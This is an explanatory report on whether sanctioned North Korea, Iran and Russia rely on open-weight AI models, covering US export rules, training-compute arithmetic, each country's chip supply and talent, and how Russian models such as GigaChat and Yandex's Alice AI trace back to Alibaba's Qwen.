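# Do North Korea, Iran and Russia Depend on Open-Weight AI Models?

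## What open weights are, how sanctions bind the three countries, and what counts as dependence

North Korea, Iran and Russia are all under heavy sanctions, and none of them can freely buy the chips used to train advanced AI models. All three still use AI models, including open-weight ones. The developers of open-weight models, mostly Chinese and American companies, put the trained parameters on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify. Whether the three countries depend on these releases matters for export policy and for estimates of what their armies and hackers can do. People on every side of the question use "depend" loosely, and defining it usefully requires some background on how developers make models and what the sanctions cover.

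### How developers train a model and how users run it

A language model is a program that performs mathematical operations on text. Its behaviour depends on numerical parameters, also called weights, of which a large model has billions. The weights begin as random numbers, so the model initially produces gibberish. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (fragments of text, often part of a word), makes it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is called a base model.

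Pretraining is the expensive stage. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models require thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Most of these chips are GPUs from the American company Nvidia. The total processing work is called compute, and the bureau treated it as a reasonable proxy for the finished model's capability.

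Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a language, task or style by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, and may need only a few GPUs. Continued pretraining falls between fine-tuning and training from scratch. It is large-scale training that starts from somebody else's weights instead of random numbers. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. It doesn't change the weights, but the machine needs enough memory to hold them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can run on one server with several GPUs.

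The gap between these costs explains why open weights matter to a country under sanctions. A government with a few hundred smuggled GPUs cannot pretrain a leading model, but it can run one that a company in Hangzhou or California has already trained. Downloading the weights lets it skip pretraining, the stage at which a shortage of chips limits it most.

### Open weights and closed services

A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners. Customers reach it through a website or an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. The provider can demand an account and a payment card, log every request, cut off a user or a whole country, and switch the model off. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic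 could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on July 1.

No such order would work on an open-weight model, because other people hold copies of it. Anyone with the file can run it without an account and without the developer seeing their requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that developers cannot recall a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Companies that favour open release describe much the same features as advantages. In July 2026, thirty-two technology companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, praised open weights for letting organisations control their own data and avoid relying on a single provider, according to Xinhua's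 *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). These benefits would appeal to a sanctioned intelligence service for the same reasons as to a hospital with confidential records. The companies and industry bodies also conceded that modified versions are hard to trace.

Use of open weights is easy to miscount because several companies publish a model's weights and also run the same model as a chatbot or API. A student in Tehran who types questions into a Chinese company's chatbot is using a hosted service, whose operator can log the questions and block the account. Users avoid both risks only by running the weights on hardware outside the developer's control. A report that Iranians "use DeepSeek" therefore doesn't show which kind of access they have.

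The free models are also good. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, a short delay for a government that cannot open an account with an American provider. Hedlin also points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Some are small enough to run on a personal device.

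### What the restrictions cover

North Korea faces the tightest rules. The UN Security Council has sanctioned it since 2006, and Resolution 2397, passed in 2017, forbids all member states to sell it machinery and electrical equipment, customs categories that include computers and chips. The United States adds a near-total trade ban. The UN sanctions remain in force, but enforcement has weakened. A UN panel of experts had tracked violations since 2009, but it disbanded after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, according to the Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026).

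The main obstacle for Iran is the US embargo, which has banned nearly all trade with the country since 1995. UN sanctions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in late September 2025 through a procedure that restores them automatically unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. The US Department of the Treasury says they include asset freezes on people and organisations involved in Iran's nuclear and missile work. For a university in Isfahan that wants GPUs for a language model, the US embargo is a much more immediate obstacle than the UN sanctions.

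Russia is under no UN sanctions, since it can veto them. Most of the restrictions on Russia date from its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments cut off exports of semiconductors, computers and a widening list of other goods. The restrictions are export controls and financial sanctions that stop short of an embargo. The Department of the Treasury finds that Russia is circumventing them to obtain American dual-use goods for its weapons.

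The US rules on advanced AI chips apply on top of these country measures. The US government wrote them in October 2022 with China in mind and extended them a year later to further groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo. That group, D:5 in the regulations, contains Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. The main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, exceeds the threshold with a score just under 5,000.

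Until recently, a company from one of these countries could lawfully rent chips in a third country that it could not import, because the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A rule of November 19, 2026 narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in D:5 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips by the same scoring method. Smaller rentals do not trigger this requirement, though the older sanctions still apply to Iran and North Korea.

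### Why published weights fall outside the export rules

All of this concerns hardware and services. Published weights have generally been exempt because of a provision much older than the current AI boom. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the US export regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website counts. The two exceptions are certain encryption software and files for manufacturing firearms. The wording leaves some room for argument over models whose licences limit who may pass them on.

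The Commerce Department has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could therefore need a licence to send an unpublished model to a customer in Moscow, but it needs none if it publishes the same file for anyone to download.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced the first US export control specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations, a category it called 4E091, with exceptions for close allies. Open-weight models of any size were exempt. Fine-tuned versions of them were also exempt if the extra training stayed within 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the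 best published model, whichever was higher.

The bureau also gave practical reasons. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". It exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one as well, reasoning that a hostile government would have no incentive to divert weights when it could download something better. In effect, the US government accepted that every country, even a sanctioned one, can get a model at least as good as the best open one.

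The rule never came into full use. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text remained in the regulations, so companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury calls risk-based decisions about compliance. The rule of November 19, 2026 formally removed most of the text, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster.

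Open-weight models kept their exemption when the rule disappeared, because the exemption never depended on that rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* traces it to the general principle that published software and technology are not subject to the export regulations, and that principle is still in place. As of early December 2026, US export law has no special category for model weights, and weights that anyone may download remain outside the export regulations.

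The exemption covers only the file. An American company that hosted a model for an Iranian ministry, or adapted one to its needs, would still violate sanctions. Washington's leverage over the Chinese models, which matter most here, is indirect, since it could penalise the companies that make them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US had not put any of these companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, for allegedly training on the answers of American models. That could change, as Lawfare notes, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions "on the table". A licensing system for weights might also face a constitutional challenge, because it is unsettled whether weights count as protected speech, a question that *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating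 AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) examines.

### Three tests for dependence

A country depends on open-weight models for a given purpose if it meets three conditions:

1. It uses open-weight models for that purpose.
2. It could not build an equal itself.
3. It has no substitute of similar quality, cost and secrecy.

"Equal" in the second condition means equal for the task. A country that cannot match the best model in the world may well be able to train one that sorts mail or transcribes speech. The third condition covers the country's other options: rented access to a closed model, a stolen one, older software, or human staff. It also accounts for secrecy, because a spy agency that cannot let a provider read its requests cannot use a foreign API, even a cheap and excellent one.

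In a hypothetical country, the customs service uses a downloaded open-weight model to read 20,000 shipping documents a day. The model extracts the right details from 96 per cent of them. The country could not train such a model, but the service's old document-reading software still gets 95 per cent right on the same machines at about the same cost. Losing the model would therefore lower accuracy by only one percentage point. The country passes the first test but fails the third, so it does not depend on open weights for reading customs documents. If its programmers also use the model to write code, and their best alternative completes a third as many tasks, the country does depend on open weights for programming.

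Most exaggerated claims about sanctioned countries treat evidence of use, the first test, as proof of dependence. For example, someone finds a Chinese or American model on a server in Pyongyang or Moscow and reports that the country depends on it.

What a country takes from an open release also matters. The simplest form of reliance is running a downloaded model unchanged. This requires inference hardware and very little expertise, and it leaves few traces outside the building where the model runs. Fine-tuning also requires suitable examples, such as Korean military texts or Persian legal documents, and people who know how to train on them. The fine-tuned model's capability still comes almost entirely from the original developer.

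A country can also build a national model by taking an open-weight model, continuing its pretraining in the country's own language, and releasing the result under a new name. The domestic contribution may be substantial, and the new name gives little indication of the model's origin. Russia's AI law of 2026 has separate categories for models with and without foreign components. Such a project is much more dependent if it needs a new foreign base every year to keep up than if it needs one only once.

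Finally, engineers can study an open model's published design and train their own weights from scratch. They might copy its mixture-of-experts layout, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This is the weakest kind of reliance, because a good technical paper could teach them much of the same, and they still have to find the compute for pretraining, which sanctions make scarce.

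An analyst assessing a real country first establishes what it could train at home, then traces what its models were built on and reads the evidence about its state programmes, covert operations and weapons. The next step is to work out what a downloaded model can do on the hardware the country has, and to compare downloading with renting, copying and stealing models. The analyst needs all of this to estimate what the country would lose if open releases stopped.

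## Estimating what each country can train at home

Whether a country could build an equally capable model itself depends partly on how long training would take. A rough estimate is the number of calculations training requires divided by the number the country's chips can perform per second. The division is easy, but finding out how many chips a sanctioned country has is much harder, and most bad estimates get that number wrong.

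### The training formula

When a model processes a token during training, each parameter that works on the token takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. The total is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The time then depends on the hardware:

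training time ≈ training operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation of 40 per cent is good for a large cluster. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, notes in *Estimation* that developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to work it out.

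The largest Russian models come from Sber, the state-controlled bank also called Sberbank. It released GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025. In the model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, an update of the same model, Sber lists 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. The card has no total for the training tokens. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software listing, puts it at 14 trillion. The estimate is then:

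6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second and finish a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations in about 88 days.

The token count is the least reliable number here. *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, a page from the GPU rental company immers.cloud, lists "over 20 trillion tokens" for the same model, which would lengthen the run to 126 days. Neither page is Sber's own. The run would therefore take roughly three to four months on 1,000 H100s.

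The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to check the formula. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million, including the later stages of training, on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed but have slower links between chips. The estimate is 17 per cent too low, but analysts usually only need to distinguish a training run of three months from one of three years, and it is accurate enough for that.

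Two other errors distort the estimate much more. One is using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active ones. For GigaChat 3 Ultra, this multiplies the estimated training time by almost 20, from 88 days to nearly five years, and makes a feasible project look impossible. The other is ignoring numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, a 2026 model with 28 billion active parameters, describes 8-bit training at every stage. The 16-bit estimate for that model could therefore be up to double the actual training time.

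By the same calculation, an old gaming card would need 1.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 4,800 years, to train GigaChat 3 Ultra. This assumes the card manages 20 trillion useful operations per second, which is generous for a card from 2018.

Using 4,800 such cards would not finish the job in one year either. During training, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the machine stores both its value and the running records used to adjust it. All 702 billion parameters must be stored, including the inactive ones, which takes about 11 terabytes. At 8 gigabytes per card, the model alone would fill about 1,400 cards, with no room left for the training text. The cards would also have to exchange results at every step over connections far slower than those between H100s in a server, so they would spend most of their time waiting for data.

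### How far this is from the frontier

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 165 times the estimate for GigaChat 3 Ultra. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, the largest runs of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

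No developer has published a figure that would confirm this, but a rough check is possible. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If those chips are two and a half times as fast as an H100, as Nvidia's next generation is, then 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation comes to about 8 × 10^26 operations, and 180 days to twice that. The best available estimate for a 2026 frontier run is therefore around 10^27 operations, give or take a factor of two or three.

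Sber released GigaChat 4, which has 41 billion active parameters, on November 26, 2026. Its developers raised the pretraining target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026). The table assumes that the 11 trillion refers to the preceding model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and that GigaChat 4 met its target. All times are for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

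| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (hypothetical) | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 6 days |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 28 billion | 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 54 days |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 88 days |
| GigaChat 4 | 41 billion | 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 144 days |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |
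| Frontier run in mid-2026 (projected) | – | – | 2.5 × 10^27 | 200 years |

All the Russian models were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* counted at least 33 models above that level. The world's largest known data centre, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, could in principle repeat the whole GigaChat 3 Ultra training run in about three hours.

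By the two estimates for 2026, a frontier model uses 150 to 500 times as much compute as GigaChat 4 did. At fivefold growth a year, that puts GigaChat 4 three to four years behind. Russian developers tend to describe a smaller gap. *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that industry leaders put it at about six months, while the machine-learning author Valery Babushkin told the news site The Bell that Russia was "about a generation and a half" behind.

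These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a lag in compute doesn't imply an equal lag in ability. Later developers can use better methods and data, so they need less training to reach a given level. GigaChat 4 solved 80.89 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 64.7 per cent for its predecessor. Sber can match good open-weight models at some tasks but falls well short at others. GigaChat 4 beat DeepSeek 4.1 by 71.26 per cent to 61.8 on a test of working through a computer's command line, but scored 23.91 per cent to DeepSeek's 43.42 on HLE, a set of hard academic questions.

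The formula covers only the final run. Developers also use compute beforehand on experiments, failed attempts and smaller test models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared companies including OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final run made up less than half of their spending on R&D compute. A country with exactly enough chips for one 88-day run would have to get everything right the first time.

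Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) provides a rough check on this. It reports that experts put the cost of developing Sber's new model at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–75 million. GigaChat 4's final run would take about 3.5 million H100-hours. That would cost about $16 million at the $4.67 an hour that immers.cloud charges for an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed. That would leave most of the experts' estimate for experiments, data and salaries.

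### Russia's chips

Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* repeats. This is the most quoted number on Russia's chip supply. For several reasons, it does not show how much of its computing power Russia has lost, though writers often treat it that way.

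The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, the route a smuggler would use. It also covers only one year's purchases, although chips bought in 2021 still work. Finally, it counts chips without measuring their speed. Sixteen H100s have more processing power than a hundred V100s, Nvidia's 2017 data-centre chip, so a country could import 84 per cent fewer chips and still add more compute than before.

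The statistics can omit large shipments. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped about 1,100 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for around $300 million. Each server of that type holds eight GPUs, for a total of nearly 9,000. That many H100s in a single cluster could train GigaChat 3 Ultra in about ten days. But the trade records don't show where the servers ended up, and they may well be scattered among dozens of buyers.

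Smuggling also makes GPUs more expensive. According to Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, GPUs for training sell for $30,000–40,000 each, and Russians pay more because parallel imports (goods brought in without the maker's consent) require extra logistics. Russian companies had not stocked up on hardware before the war, and they could no longer buy it normally when ChatGPT set off a rush for it. Many had to manage with the machines they already owned.

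Public descriptions of those machines are old but useful. The search company Yandex trained its language model YaLM 100B, released in 2022, in 65 days on 800 A100s, according to AlphaNeural's *yalm 100b*. That cluster would need about 350 days to train GigaChat 3 Ultra. Before the war, Sber disclosed two supercomputers with roughly 1,000 V100s and 700 A100s between them. The A100s alone would need 400 days to train the same model. All the chips together would need about 255 days if the two generations could run together without losing efficiency.

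Sber, a state bank, could have trained its recent models at home if it was willing to wait 255 to 400 days for a run to finish. It also has newer chips than the ones it disclosed. Its entry on a Russian benchmark, MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), lists 32 H100s for the evaluation.

The most common error in this kind of work is to infer a training cluster from a few chips or from an official announcement. Those 32 chips ran a test and were not the machine that trained the model. The use of H100s in that test therefore doesn't show that Sber has a modern training cluster. Nor does it show that the training never happened, although 32 chips would take seven and a half years to perform 3 × 10^24 operations. Sber's developers also give 16 H100s as a configuration for running GigaChat 4, but this is advice to users and has no bearing on Sber's own data centres.

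Finished models are better evidence, because they set a minimum for the computing power their developer had. Suppose Sber trained both GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and GigaChat 4 from scratch in the year after GigaChat 3 Ultra came out. By the table, that would have taken about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, enough to keep some 540 H100s busy all year in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. With experiments included, a cluster of one or two thousand H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, seems plausible. The minimum holds only if Sber trained the models from scratch on its own hardware, and confirming that requires separate evidence about what each model was built on.

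In May 2026, Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to power GigaChat, according to the Atlantic Council. It evidently wants more chips than it has, but the wording doesn't make clear whether they are for training or for serving users, or show that Sber has obtained any.

China is short of AI chips itself. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 report by Ben Cottier on a data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that the Chinese company Huawei runs on its own Ascend chips. Cottier estimates its capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by his reckoning. Going by Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Colossus 2 would probably be able to do more than 40 such runs each month by the end of 2026, and 7 per cent of that is about three. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations,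 four times as many as Sber's GigaChat 4, so Horinger alone could on paper train a dozen GigaChat 4s a month. A modest Chinese sale could therefore change Russia's position a great deal, though it would still leave Russia far from the frontier.

Russia has a computing cluster and people who know how to use it, so it can train large models at home, though slowly and expensively. It can't train the best ones. It would keep this capacity if developers stopped releasing open-weight models.

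### Iran's chips

Much less is public about Iran's hardware. Universities and companies there buy GPUs on the grey market, from dealers who bring them in through third countries. Price is the first obstacle. Mironenko puts the price of a top GPU at $30,000–40,000, so 1,000 would cost $30–40 million before any premium for risk. If Iranian dealers charged 50% more, the total would be $45–60 million, excluding servers, networking and cooling. A government can afford that, but a university department probably can't and might get a few dozen at best.

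Officials have promised to fill the gap with a national GPU farm, a shared pool of GPU servers. Counting a planned farm as existing capacity is also a mistake. A minister's figure may refer to a goal, a budget or an order that never arrived. Before using such a figure in the formula, an analyst would want to know the type of chip, how many are installed and what kind of network connects them. It would also help to see a model trained on the farm.

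Even without those facts, the formula can be used to estimate how long a farm of a given size would take to train a model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 200 A100s, a quarter of the cluster that Yandex had in 2022, could train the small model in the table, with 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, in about 89 days. They would take nearly four years to train GigaChat 3 Ultra.

A small model of that kind could be useful for Persian text, but in this scenario Iran could not build one equal to those Iranians can download. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, the free 8-billion-parameter model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, almost four times as many.

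Unreliable power also makes training harder in Iran, where cities have had rolling blackouts in recent summers. Interruptions disrupt training more than most computing because thousands of calculations have to proceed in step. Engineers save the model's state at intervals, but when the power fails, they still lose all progress since the last save and need time to restart.

However, power cuts would probably delay a training run without preventing it. If a cluster lost four hours a day to cuts and another hour to restarts and repeated work, an 88-day run would take about 112 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs less than two megawatts with cooling, which diesel generators can supply. Blackouts would hurt a university with a rack of servers in the basement much more than a priority state project. War damage to the national AI platform's facilities is a separate and possibly more serious problem.

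This evidence doesn't rule out a larger hidden cluster in Iran, perhaps in the military. But no published Iranian model would have needed one for training, whereas Sber's releases would have needed hundreds of modern GPUs. The public evidence suggests that Iran can train small models and fine-tune models built by others.

### North Korea's chips

The best public evidence on North Korea comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service. In June 2026 it reported that the North relied on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and cyber uses of AI, according to a summary by the specialist outlet NK News, carried by Ground News as *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026). The report followed up on research the institute published in November 2025.

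Press accounts of the November research named one of the cards as an Nvidia "RTX 2700", but Nvidia has never sold a card by that name. That generation included the RTX 2060, 2070 and 2080, so someone probably swapped two digits of "2070". The RTX 2070 is a gaming card from 2018 with 8 gigabytes of memory, which fits the description of old hardware. Confirming the model would require checking the Korean original.

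One card of this kind would need 4,800 years to train GigaChat 3 Ultra. A hundred of them would need about three years to train even the small model in the table, assuming they could work together without delays. Qualcomm is best known for phone processors, which can run small models inside a device, but nobody would train a large language model on them.

The same card is adequate for training smaller models. Training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model from 2015, on the usual set of 1.3 million pictures takes about 3 × 10^18 operations. One card running at 20 trillion operations per second would finish in under two days, though in practice it might take a week. A laboratory with a dozen such cards can train systems that recognise faces, vehicles or speech, and improve them every month. North Korea therefore needs no foreign weights for models of this size.

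The INSS findings cover the type of hardware, but not how many cards North Korea has or whether a secret programme has something better. A few smuggled servers with eight H100s each would be easy to hide, but even ten such servers would take about three years to train GigaChat 3 Ultra. To reach even Sber's level, North Korea would have to obtain many hundreds of modern chips and keep them working together for months, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

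### The people who train models

Training a large model takes skilled people as well as chips. The best-known figure for Russia comes from its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, who told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left Russia that year and not returned. That figure covers programmers and administrators of every kind, very few of whom can manage a large training run. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people with that skill left.

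The evidence for this group is only anecdotal. One of Mironenko's sources knew of "at least a few guys" with important positions in Yandex's language-model team who had gone abroad, some of them to OpenAI. A handful of departures from this group can matter more than thousands from others, because few people anywhere have led such work. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) blames emigration, along with the war and sanctions, for the country's widening technological gap. The Atlantic Council also points to cuts to civilian research, and notes that Russia spent about 0.94 per cent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6 per cent in China. Still, Sber went from GigaChat 3 Ultra to GigaChat 4 in a year, so it has kept or trained enough people to run a serious programme.

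According to Kiselev, Iran's technology companies boomed in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out, but members of the elite then seized the successful ones and many founders gave up. Those companies would probably have hired Iranian machine-learning engineers and bought GPUs. Kiselev gives no figure for the researchers who left, so an estimate of Iran's capacity should treat that number as unknown.

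North Korea does not let its scientists emigrate, so it has little talent flight to measure. Its engineers can read foreign papers on how to train a large model, but they lack practice. People learn to keep thousands of chips running for three months, and to notice when something goes wrong partway through, by working on a large cluster.

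## Tracing Russia's models to the models they were built on

Sber's releases are evidence that it has a cluster of several hundred modern GPUs only if the bank trained its models from scratch, and a brand name doesn't show whether it did. The best-known Russian models are Sber's GigaChat, Yandex's YandexGPT and Alice AI, T-pro from the online bank T-Bank, Cotype from the phone operator MTS, and BerryLM from the online retailer Wildberries. Most of them were built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

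### How to find a model's origin

The developer's own account is the easiest evidence to use. Companies that release weights usually post a model card, a page describing the model. T-Bank names Qwen3-32B as the base model on its card for *T-pro-it-2.1*. This is strong evidence, because a Russian company gains nothing by falsely saying that its product is built on a Chinese model. A company's claim to have trained a model from scratch is weaker evidence, because it makes the company look more capable.

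Published weights come with a configuration file that lists the number of layers, their dimensions and the name of the architecture. The architecture is the plan for the calculation, and the weights are the numbers that training produces. Two companies can use the same architecture and end up with completely different weights. Yandex's repository for YandexGPT 5 Lite, a model with 8 billion parameters, carries the tag "llama", the name of Meta's model family. Many developers adopt Llama's layout because existing software already supports it, so the tag is no evidence that Yandex copied Meta's weights. A mismatch can be more informative, because weights from a model with 61 layers don't fit one with 64 unless someone adds three layers and retrains the result.

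The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, offers a similar hint. Two models that share an identical list of 150,000 tokens may well have a common history, though a developer can also copy a tokenizer alone. Models with different tokenizers can still have a common origin, since a developer can replace the tokenizer. Russian developers have a good reason to replace a foreign one because, by the rule of thumb in Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, 100 tokens cover about 75 English words but only 35–40 Russian ones. The RuadaptQwen2.5 models, for example, are Qwen models with a vocabulary better suited to Russian, and they write Russian 30–60 per cent faster than the originals.

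The best test is to compare the models' weights. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two separate runs end with unrelated weights even if the architecture and training text are the same. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test that calculates how likely two models' similarity would be if they were independent. The paper applies it to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, of which 12 are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and nine come from independent training runs. For all 69 related pairs, the similarity would have been extremely unlikely if the models were independent. The test linked Llama 2 even to Llemma, a fine-tuned version trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training. A second version works on models with different architectures and can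 locate the parts they share.

Both versions need the weights of both models, but companies keep many models closed, so outsiders often have only the answers to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending many varied prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent and measuring how often they agree. Unrelated models also agree on easy prompts, so the testers measure how often a group of unrelated control models agrees with the parent. If, for example, the controls give the same continuation as Qwen 15 to 25 per cent of the time, a Russian model that matches Qwen 45 per cent of the time is probably a descendant, but a 22 per cent match would be inconclusive. A model trained on Qwen's answers could also score high, even if it contains none of Qwen's weights.

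*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead relies on a model's tendency to remember text from late in its training better than text from early on. If a suspect model's memory follows the order in which Alibaba fed documents to Qwen, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Alibaba would have to disclose at least part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models.

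Asking the chatbot where it came from is the least reliable method. Its answer depends on its training text, and the web has many conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants, so a model trained from scratch can identify itself as another company's model. A short round of fine-tuning is also enough to make Qwen call itself Alice.

### Yandex started from Qwen and later trained its own models

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Yandex's documentation, in which the company explains that its training started from Qwen-2.5-32B-base instead of random numbers. The quotation then moves on to a different model, Alice AI LLM, so it is easy to match the wrong base to the wrong product. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, link the Qwen-2.5-32B weights to YandexGPT 5 Pro. Alice AI LLM started from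 the much larger Qwen3-235B. The admission doesn't cover every Yandex model. YandexGPT 5 Lite, for example, is a quarter of the size of Qwen-2.5-32B, so it can't be a straightforward continuation of it.

Yandex introduced the Alice AI family on October 28, 2025, to power its assistant. *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, an entry in the LLM Reference model directory, describes Alice AI LLM as a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Yandex started from open-source weights, then ran full pretraining and fine-tuning on its own data. This is large-scale continued pretraining, and Yandex's contribution may be considerable. Yandex says that starting from Qwen cut training to about a tenth of the time it would have taken from random weights.

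The training formula gives a rough estimate of that time. Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The 800 A100s that Yandex used for its 2022 model would need about 550 days to repeat that run. A tenth of that is 55 days. Yandex probably has newer chips now, which would shorten both times but keep the ratio the same.

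In September 2026 Yandex published two base models that it had trained from scratch. One, Alice AI Search Pretrain (CNews, *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain*, 2026), already underlies the quick AI answers in Yandex's search engine (Cherkesova, *Яндекс открыл свою ИИ-модель для разработчиков*). The other, Alice AI Foundation LLM, has 80 billion parameters and went through its full training on Yandex's data without anyone else's weights (Darth Sahara, *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, 2026). Yandex is using this experimental version to test designs for a future reasoning model (Open Systems, *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель*, 2026). Its release therefore doesn't show that Yandex has replaced the Qwen-based model behind its assistant.

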